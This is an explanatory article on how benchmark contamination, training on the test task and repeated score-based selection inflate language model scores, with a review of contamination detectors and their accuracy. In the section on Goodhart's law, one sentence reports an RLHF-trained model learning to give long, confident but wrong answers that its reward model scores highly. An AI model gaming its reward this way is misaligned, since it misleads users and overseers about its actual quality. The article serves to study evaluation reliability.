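# Benchmark contamination and recipe co-evolution: how training recipes come to optimise the metrics that judge them

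## How benchmarks and training recipes shape each other

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare AI models. Companies that build large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, publish benchmark scores when they release a model. They also use the scores during development to decide how to train it. The best-known problem with this is benchmark contamination, in which a benchmark's questions or answers, verbatim or reworded, get into the training data, and the model does well partly because it trained on them. Scores can also become a less reliable measure of ability without any leak. Developers keep the training methods that raise the score, and benchmark makers change the test once every model does well on it. After a few rounds, it is hard to tell how much of a rise comes from a better model and how much from a better fit to the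 test.

*The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Hardt, 2025) reduces benchmarking to a simple procedure: split the data into a training set and a test set, let competitors do what they like with the first, and rank their models on the second. According to *There Are Futures That Benchmark-Driven AI Cannot See* (Lotfi, Iranmanesh and colleagues, 2026), DARPA, the US defence research agency, did the most to push AI towards shared tests of this kind from 1987 on. These tests gave the field an agreed way to compare rival theories of intelligence, which it had lacked.

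Language model developers still share test sets, but each now picks its own training data and treats the choice as part of the design, as Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt point out in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (2024). Two models with different scores may therefore differ in ability, or only in how closely their training data resembled the test.

### What goes into a recipe

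A training recipe consists of the data, training objective, settings and order of stages used to turn a starting model into a finished one. A modern recipe usually begins with pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next word, or piece of a word, across an enormous body of text. This produces a base model, which can continue a passage fluently but doesn't reliably answer questions.

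The next stage is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which developers train the model to imitate example answers written by people or other models. Preference optimisation follows. It uses pairs of answers to the same prompt, with the better one labelled, and makes the better answer more likely relative to the worse. The common baseline, direct preference optimisation (DPO), learns from these pairs directly. An older approach, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), first trains a separate reward model to predict which answer people prefer, then trains the language model to score well with it. Recipes now often add reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. The model writes many attempts at a maths or coding problem, a program marks them, and training makes attempts like the successful ones more likely.

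An alignment recipe is a training recipe meant to make a model helpful, honest and safe. Developers usually apply one after pretraining, to a saved model called the starting checkpoint.

Each stage of training involves choices, such as how much code to include in the pretraining mix or when to stop fine-tuning, and theory settles few of them. Nathan Lambert, who worked on Tülu 3 and Olmo 3, two language models with openly documented recipes, says in his lecture *The Evolution of Frontier Model Evaluation* that developers use benchmark scores to choose data mixes, training settings and which checkpoint to release.

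### How answers become scores

The simplest scoring rule is exact match, in which a program extracts the final answer from the model's output and compares it with a key. Two frequently cited benchmarks are scored this way, MMLU (a multiple-choice test of world knowledge) and GSM8K (school-level maths word problems). Exact match is repeatable but brittle, and Lambert warns that a formatting mismatch can take a model's score from 60% to nearly zero. Part of a recipe's gain on such a test can therefore come from teaching the model to end its answers in the right format.

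Coding problems often have no single right answer to match, so benchmarks run the model's program against a set of tests. Developers commonly report pass@k, the probability that at least one of *k* attempts passes. To estimate it for each problem, they generate *n* attempts, where *n* is larger than *k*, count the *c* that pass, and compute 1 − C(*n*−*c*, *k*)/C(*n*, *k*), where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* things from *a*. The fraction is the chance that *k* attempts drawn from the *n* all fail. Any program that passes the tests counts as correct, including one with the expected outputs typed straight into the code.

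Answers to open-ended requests, such as "write a condolence letter to a colleague", can't be checked against an answer key or a test, so developers use an LLM judge, a language model that grades an answer or picks the better of two. Preference training works in a very similar way, and Lambert notes that the early judged benchmarks imitated RLHF.

### The loop

MMLU and GSM8K show how a benchmark becomes standard. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues describe them as arguably the most influential benchmarks of 2022 to 2024. The announcements of GPT-4, Claude 3, Gemini and Llama 3 all featured them prominently, and a widely read public leaderboard included both, so people would have questioned a company that left them out.

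When a benchmark score matters enough, developers tune for it. Google's Gemma team and Meta's Llama 3 team chose their pretraining mixtures by training on different blends and checking which did best on benchmarks. Lambert says a lab usually works on about 50 evaluations internally, using a method called hillclimbing, in which developers try a change and keep it if the score goes up. This tuning accumulates. Lotfi and colleagues observe that an established method benefits from years of adjusted settings and training recipes, and that developers must redo most of that work for a new method before anyone can compare the two fairly.

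Scores on a benchmark rise until the test stops being useful. Deveci and Ataman (2025), in *The Ouroboros of Benchmarking*, collected the official results of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google models on 52 benchmarks. At least one of the three model families had passed 80% on 27 of them. Of the remaining 25 benchmarks, 15 dated from 2025 and eight from 2024. Once their models did well on a benchmark, companies tended to report it less often or drop it, and moved to harder tests or harder subsets of old ones. SWE-bench, a test of fixing real software bugs, has gone through several versions.

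And with the new test in place, tuning starts again. The influence runs both ways, since benchmark makers write tests for whatever developers are currently training models to do. Lambert divides the recent past into four eras on this basis:

| Period | What training aimed at | Typical benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| 2022–23 | Basic knowledge and chat style | MMLU, MT-Bench, AlpacaEval |
| 2023–24 | A wider set of skills, including maths, code and safety | GSM8K, MATH, HumanEval, IFEval |
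| 2024–26 | Long reasoning and tool use | GPQA Diamond, Humanity's Last Exam, SWE-bench |
| 2026 | Whole pieces of professional work | Terminal-Bench, GDPval, APEX |

Recipe co-evolution is a loop in which a benchmark becomes standard, developers tune recipes on it, scores rise, someone revises or replaces the benchmark, and developers tune again. The term isn't established. The nearest published wording is in *Benchmark Health Index* (2026), which refers to tracking a benchmark's efficacy "as it co-evolves with model advancements".

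The late stage of the loop, when the leading models become hard to tell apart on a benchmark, appears to be common. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) examined 60 text benchmarks and found 29 of them highly saturated in this sense. The exact count should be treated with caution because it depends on how the paper calculates statistical error. Its saturation index compares the gap between the first and fifth model with the error in that gap. To stop very large tests from dominating, it computes the error as if each test had only the square root of its real number of questions. As a result, a four-point gap between the first and fifth model still counts as high saturation on a 1,000-question test with scores near 90%. Using the real number of questions barely changed the ranking of benchmarks, but only 18% of them stayed in the same saturation band. The ranking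 is therefore more reliable than the finding that nearly half the benchmarks are highly saturated.

Akhtar and colleagues' evidence on what causes saturation is suggestive. Saturation was more common among older benchmarks (55% of those over five years old, against 43% of those under two), but this simple trend was not statistically significant. Keeping the test questions private made no visible difference, though the sample included only four private benchmarks. Akhtar and colleagues think the pattern is consistent with repeated optimisation against a fixed target, but say their data can't establish this as the cause. They also stress that saturation can be good news, because when every leading model does well on a sound test, models may have mastered the task.

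Deveci and Ataman's data are also mixed. A model that improves on one benchmark generally improves on others of the same type, as we would expect if the progress were real. Yet scores often drop when a new benchmark in the same area appears, and we can't tell from published scores alone whether the new benchmark is harder or contamination had inflated the old scores.

### Taking a score gain apart

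Separating them takes a second test. Call the benchmark on which developers developed or selected a recipe the target benchmark, and call a test of the same ability that played no part in that work a fresh test. Then:

score gain = gain that also appears on a fresh test + target-only gain + noise

Suppose a team applies a new recipe to a starting checkpoint, and the score on a public maths benchmark rises from 60% to 72%. The team then pays teachers to write a second test of the same kind and difficulty, which nobody consulted while working on the recipe. The starting checkpoint scores 59% on this test and the finished model scores 66%, so 7 points of the 12-point gain carry over.

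Some of those 5 points could be noise. Language models usually pick their words with some randomness, so the same model gets a slightly different score each time. If each of the four scores in the example has a standard deviation of half a point, the remainder, which comes from adding and subtracting all four, has a standard deviation of one point (half a point times the square root of four). A remainder of 5 is much larger than that, but the team could not have distinguished a remainder of 1 from noise. This calculation leaves out the luck of which questions the teachers wrote, which can matter more on a short test. Noise also varies a lot by benchmark. Lambert's team reran evaluations three times on 14 models and found a standard deviation of 0.22 points on MMLU but 1.48 on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions.

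In 2024, Zhang and colleagues wrote GSM1k, a fresh counterpart to GSM8K, and some models' accuracy was up to 8% lower on it, according to the summary in *EsoLang-Bench* (2026). Because the gap differed from model to model, a slightly harder test can't fully explain it. *Pitfalls of Evaluating Language Models with Open Benchmarks* (2025) describes versions of BART, a small and dated language model, that the researchers deliberately overfitted to public test material. These models scored well on parts of HELM, Stanford's evaluation suite, but did not generalise meaningfully, so nearly all of the gain was limited to the benchmark.

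The first term in the equation can also include more than ability. If a recipe drills a model in multiple choice and the fresh test is also multiple choice, the drilling raises both scores, and the subtraction counts that improvement as gain that carries over. How different the fresh test should be depends on what the score is meant to measure.

Overfitting to a benchmark is harder to identify in alignment recipes. A maths answer is right or wrong regardless of who marks it, but Lotfi and colleagues argue that "aligned" and "safe" lack this kind of ground truth, and that people have to construct the criteria by deliberation. If so, two careful teams could write honesty tests that measure rather different things, and a gain on only one test might reflect the teams' disagreement about honesty more than overfitting. Drift is a growing gap between a benchmark score and the ability or behaviour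 behind it, whatever the mix of causes.

### Where target-only gain comes from

Four sources account for most of it, and a recipe can draw on several at once.

- Leaked items: the benchmark's own questions or answers get into the training data, and the model can reproduce answers it couldn't have worked out.
- Training on the test task: developers train on material of the same kind as the benchmark, without its actual items, and the model learns the test's format and conventions along with whatever it learns of the subject.
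- Repeated selection: developers try many versions of a recipe and keep the one that scores best on the same benchmark, which favours versions that happen to suit those particular questions.
- A grader that shares a source with the training signal: the judge that marks the benchmark also supplied the training feedback, or closely resembles whatever did, so the model picks up that judge's tastes and blind spots.

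People often describe all of these as examples of Goodhart's law. The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that statistical regularities in monetary policy tended to collapse once policymakers used them for control. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern popularised the version people quote now: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) applies the law to benchmarks broadly, and treats training on leaked items, selective reporting and tuning to raters' preferences as one failure.

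Goodhart's law applies when people optimise for a measure, so it doesn't cover accidental leaks. A web crawl can collect a benchmark's questions without anyone trying to raise the score, and the score would be too high even if no developer ever looked at it.

In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) divide the law into distinct mechanisms. One of their examples is almost exactly training on the test task. In it, a teacher coaches general test-taking skills, and scores on two tests become less correlated, though the pupils aren't necessarily worse off. Using the same grader for training and evaluation looks more like their extremal case, where optimisation pushes a measure into a range where its earlier relationship to the goal no longer holds. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives an example from RLHF, in which a model learns to write long,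 confident answers that the reward model scores highly but that are wrong.

Of these sources, repeated selection fits Goodhart's law best, because all the damage comes from using the score as a target. It can happen even when no test question has entered the training data and the grader is fair. In Manheim and Garrabrant's simplest model, the measure equals the goal plus some random error. Picking the candidate with the highest measure therefore also favours lucky errors, so the winner's true quality will tend to fall short of its score. Manheim and Garrabrant regard this effect as unavoidable with any inexact measure. Hiding the test questions doesn't prevent it as long as developers can submit a model, see the score and try again.

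## Test questions that leak into training data

Leaked test items are the simplest source of target-only gain to define, but they are hard to confirm because few developers publish their training data and a leaked copy often differs from the original. *A Comprehensive Survey of Contamination Detection Methods in Large Language Models* (Ravaut, Ding and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes leaks of a benchmark's questions alone, which familiarise a model with the test's wording and subject matter, from leaks that include the answers.

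### How the questions get in

Benchmark makers usually post their questions online, where web crawlers collect them. In 2021 Dodge and colleagues searched C4, a large web crawl used for pretraining, for the contents of common benchmarks. Ravaut and colleagues report that the share found ranged from under 2% to over 50%, depending on the benchmark. Some benchmarks also take their material from the web. The reading tests SQuAD 2.0 and QuAC use passages from Wikipedia, and OpenAI found that nearly all of both tests overlapped with GPT-3's training data.

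People also reword test questions, translate them and paste them into chatbots. Fu, Uzuner and colleagues (2025), in *Does Data Contamination Detection Work (Well) for LLMs?*, call training on such variants indirect contamination, and note that OpenAI trains on user conversations, which could include them. Test questions can also leak through synthetic data. Developers often train a model on text that a different model wrote, and that text may resemble a benchmark's items if the model that wrote it had trained on them. *Skywork-Reward* (2024) reports that its preference dataset contained prompts from RewardBench, a test of reward models. The developers traced the overlap to a subset of prompts that a language model had generated.

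Preference datasets need many varied prompts, and benchmarks are a convenient source. The questions from a well-known honesty test ended up in alignment training this way.

### TruthfulQA and UltraFeedback

UltraFeedback is a public preference dataset that many open alignment recipes have used. To build it, Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2023) collected 63,967 prompts, had four models from a pool of 17 answer each one, and asked GPT-4 to rate the answers for instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness. To cover truthfulness, they included "all instructions from TruthfulQA", a benchmark of 817 questions that test whether a model repeats popular misconceptions.

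The reported contamination is real, and the dataset's makers disclosed it. It may also extend beyond the questions to the answers. Cui and colleagues explain that TruthfulQA's reference answers make it easier for the rater to judge honesty, which suggests that GPT-4's ratings contain some information from those answers. The team checked for contamination against only three other test sets and removed the 48 matches it found. It advised anyone using the data to check it against their own benchmarks.

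YodelJudo asked in *TruthfulQA contamination*, a discussion thread on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, whether a model trained on UltraFeedback had inherited the dataset's TruthfulQA contamination, and pointed to two cleaned versions. One came from the Allen Institute for AI, which developed Tülu 3. *Tulu 3* (2024) lists UltraFeedback among the datasets the team modified because of contamination, and doesn't list TruthfulQA among the dataset's contents. *SmolTulu* (2024) still found 0.61% of TruthfulQA, or about five questions, in the resulting preference data. The original mix remains in use. *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice* (2025), a study of DPO, uses UltraFeedback prompts and lists TruthfulQA among their sources.

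An alignment recipe that uses the original UltraFeedback trains the model on rated answers to TruthfulQA's questions, while a recipe with different preference data doesn't. If the first model scores higher on TruthfulQA, the recipe may have made it more truthful, or the model may have learned which answers to those 817 questions the rater scored highly.

### Searching the training data

A developer who has the training data can search it for test questions. The usual method looks for shared n-grams, which are runs of *n* consecutive words or tokens (the word pieces that a model reads and writes). The Tülu 3 team's rule works as follows:

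1. Take a test question and a training prompt, and find every run of eight tokens that appears in both.
2. Mark each token of the test question that lies inside one of those runs.
3. If more than 50% of the question's tokens are marked, count it as overlapping with that training prompt.
4. If a training dataset overlaps with more than 2% of a benchmark's questions, treat the dataset as contaminated.

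Suppose a 40-token maths problem appears in the training data with only the twentieth token, a number, changed. Every eight-token run that includes the changed number fails to match, but the runs on either side still cover the other 39 tokens, so the rule catches the copy. If someone rewords the problem so that no eight tokens in a row match the original, the overlap drops to zero.

The Tülu 3 team dropped some contaminated datasets entirely and removed only the matching examples from others. It removed 11.3% of NuminaMath-TIR, a maths dataset that overlapped with the MATH benchmark, and 5.4% of a set of real chatbot conversations that overlapped with safety tests.

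Developers use different rules to decide when a test item counts as contaminated, which makes their contamination figures hard to compare. Ravaut and colleagues list 13-word runs for GPT-3, 50-character strings for GPT-4, and ten-token runs with up to four mismatches for Llama 2. *DataComp-LM* (2024) notes that a threshold of 20% token overlap might flag many uncontaminated items, while 80% might miss contaminated ones. On two multiple-choice benchmarks, HellaSwag and PIQA, *Evaluation data contamination in LLMs* (2024) found that counting only matches in the answer ordered items better than counting matches anywhere.

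To find reworded copies of test questions, developers can turn each text into an embedding, a list of numbers that places similar texts close together, and look for near neighbours. *Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-8B-Instruct Technical Report* (2025) describes a check that runs exact matching, then 8-gram matching, then embedding comparison. The Tülu 3 team also tried embeddings, but found it hard to tell a paraphrase from a different question on the same topic. Ravaut and colleagues describe Yang and colleagues' LLM decontaminator, which handles this by using GPT-4 to judge whether any of the nearest neighbours is too close to the test item.

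Some teams look for leaked test questions mainly where a leak would do most harm. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes filtering the later part of pretraining, because earlier research suggested that models memorise most strongly near the end of training. N-gram matching remains standard even for newer benchmarks that test long tasks on a computer. *Tmax* (2026) looked for 13-token runs shared between its training tasks and Terminal-Bench 2.0 and found none. It compared only the task descriptions, so it would have missed a training task with the same solution but a different description.

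Filtering can also miss word-for-word copies. *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (2026) describes a model that screens prompts for attacks on chatbots. Its developers compared the training data with several test sets during development, including Aegis-2.0. When they searched again after training, 21.3% of the 1,964 Aegis-2.0 test prompts still overlapped with the training data, including 176 substantive word-for-word matches. The paper adds that this search can't detect translated copies, which is a real gap because the model was tested in both Russian and English.

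Outsiders usually can't run any of these searches. Fu and colleagues found that none of the top ten models on a public leaderboard in October 2024 had disclosed its training data.

### Testing the model itself

An auditor who can't see the training data has to look for traces of contamination in the model's behaviour. The methods they can try depend on their access to the model. Ravaut and colleagues distinguish three levels of access. White-box access includes the model's weights, grey-box access provides the probabilities it assigns to tokens, and black-box access provides only its written output.

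**Min-K%** needs token probabilities. The idea is that an unfamiliar text usually contains a few words the model finds very surprising, and a text from its training data contains fewer. For a text *x*, the auditor finds the K% of tokens to which the model gave the lowest probability, calls this set *E*, and averages their log probabilities:

Min-K%(*x*) = (1/|*E*|) × Σ log *p*(*x*ₜ | *x*₁, …, *x*ₜ₋₁), summed over the tokens *x*ₜ in *E*

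For a 50-token question with K set to 20, the score is the average log-probability of the ten least expected tokens. A score closer to zero means the model assigned those tokens higher probability, which suggests that the question was in its training data. Plain, predictable questions also score high, whether or not they were in the training data.

**The order-permutation test** also needs token probabilities. Oren and colleagues proposed it in 2024. Many benchmarks list their questions in an arbitrary order, and a model that never trained on the file has no reason to prefer that order to any other. The auditor joins the questions in the published order, records how likely the model finds the whole sequence, and repeats this with many random shuffles. Then:

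*p* = (1 + number of shuffled orders at least as likely as the published one) / (number of shuffles + 1)

If none of 99 shuffles is as likely under the model as the published order, *p* is 1/100. When the published order is arbitrary, the test puts a valid limit on the rate of false alarms, which few other methods do. But it can detect only leaks that kept the questions together in their original order, so it would miss questions that a developer mixed into a shuffled fine-tuning set. Fu and colleagues also doubt that its assumption about order holds for coding and reasoning tasks.

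**CoDeC**, short for Contamination Detection via Context, works on a whole dataset. Zawalski, Boubdir and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Data Contamination in LLMs via In-Context Learning*, start from the observation that an example question usually helps a model predict the next question from an unfamiliar dataset, because it shows the format and vocabulary. If the model has memorised the dataset, the example adds little and can disturb what it remembers. For each item, the auditor measures the model's average log probability on the text, first alone and then with another item from the same dataset placed before it. The contamination score is the share of items on which the added example lowered confidence:

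S = (1/*N*) × (number of items where log probability with context − log probability without context < 0)

About 100 items are enough for a stable score. Zawalski and colleagues needed only token probabilities to calculate it.

**Reproduction prompts** need only the model's written output. The auditor gives the model the first half of a test item and checks whether it produces the rest word for word, or names the benchmark and asks for examples. OpenAI used prompts like these to probe SWE-bench Verified, a vetted subset of SWE-bench. A long exact match is strong evidence that the item was in the training data, since a model is very unlikely to produce one by chance. A failure is only weak evidence that the item was absent, because models generally need repeated exposure to a text before they can recite it, according to research that Fu and colleagues review.

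### How often the detectors are right

Researchers usually grade item-level detectors by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen seen item gets a score that more strongly indicates contamination than a randomly chosen unseen item does. Random guessing gives an AUC of 50%.

Fu and colleagues reviewed 50 papers on detecting contamination and identified eight assumptions behind the methods, such as that models assign higher probability to text they were trained on. They tested three of these assumptions on models with known training data, taking seen and unseen items from the same sources. On pretraining data, every metric they tried performed close to guessing. On fine-tuning data, results varied widely, from an average AUC of 52% on one medical dataset to 99.4% for the best metric on another. This is broadly what we would expect if a model is trained on each pretraining text once or twice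 in an enormous mix, but can memorise a small fine-tuning set.

Earlier studies reported better results, often because the seen and unseen texts also differed in some other way. When Fu and colleagues took the seen items from one source and the unseen items from another, the AUC depended mainly on which source was easier to predict. An auditor who compares old Wikipedia articles with new ones may be detecting when the articles were written rather than whether the model was trained on them.

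*The Poisoned Chalice of LLM Evaluation Report* (Katzy, Al-Kaswan and colleagues, 2026) describes the Poisoned Chalice competition, which asked entrants to identify which code files a model had trained on. To try to remove vocabulary clues, the organisers trained a simple classifier to separate seen from unseen files by their vocabulary, then kept only the files it got wrong. On the model StarCoder2-3B, Min-K% reached an AUC of 59.7%. The winning entry, SERSEM, reached 77.3%, and 75.3% on a model that entrants could not use in development. SERSEM gives more weight to what a human programmer adds, such as comments and unusual names. It also uses the model's internal activations, so it needs white-box access. Given one seen and one unseen file, SERSEM would still rate the unseen file as more likely to be training data nearly a quarter of the time. The task was also easier than most benchmark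 audits in one respect, because a whole code file contains far more text than a typical test question.

Pooling evidence across a dataset should help, because weak signals add up. Zawalski and colleagues reported a dataset-level AUC of 99.9% for CoDeC, against 78.5% for Min-K%. But their unseen datasets were recent benchmarks, news and websites, which also differed in kind from the training data. *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing* (Zarzecki, Dubiński and Cygert, 2026) sets a harder task. Many benchmarks have a training split, which developers may use, and a test split, which they should keep out of training. An auditor needs to know which of the two a model has trained on.

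They tested CoDeC alongside two forms of dataset inference, which compares the model's behaviour on the suspect questions with its behaviour on a reference set it can't have seen. LLM Dataset Inference uses real questions as the reference, and Post-Hoc Dataset Inference has a language model write them. Across 25 models, the three methods gave the right answer in 201 of 335 cases, or 60%. The paper's tables break down like this:

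| Method | Reference set | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| LLM Dataset Inference | Real, unseen questions | 105 of 144 |
| Post-Hoc Dataset Inference | Questions written by a model | 25 of 47 |
| CoDeC | None | 71 of 144 |

The 60% figure makes the methods look better than they are. The same tables imply that the model had not trained on the data in about 220 of the 335 cases, so a detector that always answered "no" would have been right slightly more often. However, the count treats CoDeC's inconclusive scores as failures, which lowers its result.

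Each method failed for a different reason. LLM Dataset Inference did well when the reference matched the suspect data. But on OLMo 2, whose training data is public, it wrongly flagged the training splits of MMLU and of DROP, a reading test, apparently because those splits differ from the test splits in style or difficulty. The generator in Post-Hoc Dataset Inference had too little text to learn from, only 2,000 documents, and a simple classifier could often tell its references from real text. When Zarzecki and colleagues used references from a generator given nearly the full dataset, correct answers rose from 12 of 32 to 23 of 32. CoDeC gave nearly the same score to both splits of a dataset when a model had trained on only one. It appears to measure how familiar a model is with a kind of text, which doesn't prove that the test questions leaked.

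*When Is Benchmark Contamination Detectable?* (2026) sorts failures like these into two types. An audit is invalid if its clean reference doesn't match the suspect data, because a difference between them may then reflect content rather than a leak. Such an audit can flag a model that never trained on the test questions. An audit is underpowered if the comparison is fair but too small to reveal the leak, so it can miss a contaminated model. A larger sample fixes only the second problem, and makes the first worse because it makes a bad comparison look precise.

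*Excess Separability* (2026) proposes to remedy the mismatch by having benchmark makers set aside a random part of each test when they write it, as a matched twin to be released separately or only on request. Later auditors would then have a fair reference without commissioning one. ARC, HellaSwag, MATH and MMLU all lack such a twin.

Detectors make mistakes, so another approach is to limit how much contamination remains after filtering. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Controllable Contamination Detection for Reliable LLM Evaluation with Statistical Guarantees*, combine several detectors to filter leaked items out of a benchmark. Their method, FTD, keeps the expected share of leaked items among those it retains within a limit the user chooses. With a limit of 10%, a filtered test of 400 questions should contain on average no more than 40 that leaked. In their experiments, FTD left less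 contamination behind than existing methods. But if much of a benchmark has leaked and the detectors can barely tell which items, FTD can meet a strict limit only by discarding most of the questions.

### When reinforcement learning comes later

Most of these methods date from when models learned mainly by imitating text. Reinforcement learning, which now often follows that stage, can hide an earlier leak.

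Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models*, deliberately contaminated the fine-tuning data of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. They mixed in half the questions from each of six maths and science benchmarks, with worked answers from a stronger model. They fine-tuned a second copy of the model on clean data only, then gave both copies a short round of reinforcement learning on clean problems.

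Before the reinforcement learning, a detector based on the model's loss (which is higher for text the model assigns a lower probability) had an AUC of 75.5%. Afterwards its AUC was 61.3%, and with more training it approached 50%. The AUC of LiRA, a stronger detector that assumes knowledge of the training data's distribution, fell from 89.1% to 80.1%. Extra supervised fine-tuning on clean data did not hide the leak in this way.

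Much of the score inflation remained after reinforcement learning. The contaminated copy's average fell from 47.2% to 45.6%, while the clean copy's rose from 38.4% to 40.5%. Wang and colleagues put the remaining inflation at 7.1 points, but they compare the contaminated copy after reinforcement learning with the clean copy before it. The gap between the two copies was 8.8 points before reinforcement learning and 5.0 points after both had received it.

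A leak at the end of training was even harder to detect. When the team fine-tuned finished reasoning models on test questions with worked solutions, one model's average score rose from 48.4% to 60.1%, yet nearly all the detectors performed close to guessing. The models had also become more confident on similar questions they hadn't trained on, so seen and unseen questions looked alike.

Questions can also leak into the reinforcement learning stage. Because this stage gives the model no reference text to imitate, the traces that likelihood methods look for may never form. Tao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Data Contamination from Reinforcement Learning Post-training for Large Language Models*, put half the questions from two maths competitions into such training and found that existing detectors performed close to chance. Their alternative, Self-Critique, prompts the model to solve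 a problem twice, the second time by a different route, and compares how uncertain the model was at each step of the two answers. If the pattern barely changes, the model may be stuck on a line of reasoning that training rewarded. Self-Critique improved AUC by up to 30% over earlier methods. It needs token probabilities, so outsiders can't apply it to a model that returns only text.

### Exposure and inflation

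A sound positive result from a contamination test shows that a model was trained on test material, but not how much this raised its score. Sometimes it did not raise the score at all. After the Skywork team removed the RewardBench prompts from its preference data and retrained with the same settings, its reward models scored higher on RewardBench. *Skywork-Reward* suggests that many of the removed pairs conflicted with the benchmark's preferences. *DataComp-LM* found that removing HellaSwag items from the training data did not lower the HellaSwag score. When Wang and colleagues leaked test questions only into a short round of reinforcement learning, the scores did not differ significantly from those of clean training.

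In other cases the effect is clear, as in the same team's fine-tuning experiment. The Tülu 3 team saw small drops in performance after several rounds of decontamination, though removing test items also removes some ordinary practice material. Exposure to test questions may also distort conclusions about what a recipe does. Suspected exposure is one proposed explanation for why some Qwen models improved at maths when researchers rewarded them at random.

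Many developers estimate how much contamination inflates a model's score by comparing its results on test items that overlap with its training data and items that don't. OpenAI did this for GPT-4 and concluded that contamination had very little effect, while Meta found that it did affect Llama 3's results on PIQA and HellaSwag. This comparison can mislead because the two groups of items may differ in difficulty. Famous questions get copied around the web more, and they may be easier for reasons unrelated to the copying.

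Benchmarks for AI agents, which act through software tools, have the same problem, and their answers can leak in more ways. *Measurement-First Auditing of Agentic Leaderboards* (2026) distinguishes confirmed leaks from opportunities for exposure, including an agent looking up the answer during the test. It also compares how well agents locate the right file in benchmark problems and in matched public problems. The leading agents did better on the benchmark problems, but the differences were too uncertain to rule out no difference at all, and even a clear difference would not have shown that training contamination was the cause.

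Measuring how much a leak inflates scores requires a comparison in which only exposure to the leaked items differs. A developer can train two copies of a model, one with the leaked items and one without. An outsider has to compare the model's scores on the suspect benchmark and on a closely matched fresh test, as the ConStat method does, but the gap can also include gains from training on similar questions.

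## Training on the kind of task a benchmark sets

A developer can remove every leaked test question from the training data and still raise a model's score by training it on other questions of the same kind. Each MMLU question, for example, has four lettered answers to choose from. A base model trained almost entirely on ordinary web text may have learned the relevant fact and still fail to reply with the right letter. Training on unrelated multiple-choice quizzes can fix that and raise the score, even though the model has learned nothing new about the subjects tested.

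Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues coined the term "training on the test task" for training a model on the kind of task a benchmark sets. They show that this can badly distort comparisons between models, though they don't regard it as cheating.

### How practice gets into a recipe

Developers used to do most of their training on benchmark-style tasks after pretraining. From late 2023, their technical reports began to describe it during pretraining too. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues give four examples. The developers of Qwen, Olmo 1.7 and MAP-Neo put instruction data (requests paired with good responses) into the pretraining mix, and the developers of StableLM 2 rewrote some of the pretraining text to look more like question answering.

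*Olmo 3* describes in unusual detail how its developers trained on benchmark-style tasks without needing any test questions. They added a "midtraining" stage of 100 billion tokens after the main pretraining run, and tested candidate datasets for it in short training runs. For one dataset, GPT-4o mini rewrote Reddit discussions as multiple-choice questions. A run with half its data from this source scored 3 points higher on MMLU than a run on web text alone. For another, the developers took the 7,500 problems in the training set of MATH, a competition maths benchmark, and generated 100 similar problems from each, with solutions. A run that included these raised the model's MATH score by 13.2 points and its GSM8K score by 13.9.

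The Olmo team kept such data out of the main pretraining run, partly because it tends to have "an outsized impact on evaluation results". A small amount can hide the effect of the other data the developers are trying to assess.

Choosing ordinary web text by its effect on benchmarks can have a similar result, as with the Gemma and Llama 3 mixtures. The Olmo 3 team chose their mixture by training many tiny models on different mixtures, fitting a formula that predicts performance on each task from the mixture, and picking the one with the best predicted average. When they changed the test suite to emphasise maths, coding or question answering, the procedure produced mixtures that favoured the emphasised skill.

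*Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025), a study from Apple, scored web documents by their similarity to example questions from the training sets of ten standard benchmarks, including MMLU. Models trained on the top-scoring tenth of the text performed as well as models trained on data from the best existing filters, with 35–55% of the compute.

The gain did not extend to other tests. With 7-billion-parameter models, the targeted data averaged 66.5 on the ten benchmarks, against 64.8 for a strong existing filter called DCLM-Baseline. On 39 other benchmarks, the targeted data scored 44.2 and DCLM-Baseline 46.3. This comparison is imperfect because those 39 tests come from the DCLM project's own evaluation suite, and that project also chose its filter by checking benchmark results. Leaked items can't explain the gain, since removing text that overlapped with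 the test questions changed the average by only 0.2 points.

### Older and newer models at equal compute

Without the training data, outsiders can't measure directly how much practice a model has had. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found an indirect way. They tested 56 base models, from 70 million to 70 billion parameters, and split them at November 2023, around the time developers began to report these practices. Then they asked how much better the newer models did for the same amount of pretraining compute, using this regression:

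*A* = *α* · max(0, log *C* − *c*ₑ) + *θN* + *r* + *ε*

- *A* is the model's accuracy on the benchmark.
- *C* is its pretraining compute in FLOPs, or arithmetic operations, estimated as 6 × parameters × training tokens. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on 2 trillion tokens used about 8.4 × 10²².
- *c*ₑ is the point on the log-compute scale at which models start to do better than guessing.
- *α* is how fast accuracy rises with log compute beyond that point.
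- *N* is 1 for a model trained after November 2023 and 0 for an older one.
- *θ* is the average advantage of newer models at equal compute, the quantity of interest.
- *r* is the accuracy of random guessing, which is 25% on a test with four options.
- *ε* is random noise.

On MMLU, *θ* was 0.073, so a newer model scored about 7 points higher than an older one with the same compute. On GSM8K, the advantage was 19 points. Taken at face value, these results would mean that developers had become much better at turning compute into ability.

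Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues then fine-tuned all 56 models on the same data for each benchmark. For MMLU they used about 100,000 questions from other multiple-choice benchmarks, and for GSM8K about 600,000 maths examples from two public datasets. When they repeated the regression, the difference between newer and older models was about half a point on each benchmark and no longer statistically significant. The older models often started at chance level and made double-digit gains, while the newer ones gained comparatively little.

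Models also moved in the rankings, by an average of 4.8 places on MMLU and 7.7 on GSM8K, and one moved 21 places. Before the extra training, the Qwen 1.5 family looked clearly better than Llama 2 and Pythia, and every Pythia model was at chance level. Afterwards, accuracy depended on compute in nearly the same way for all three families.

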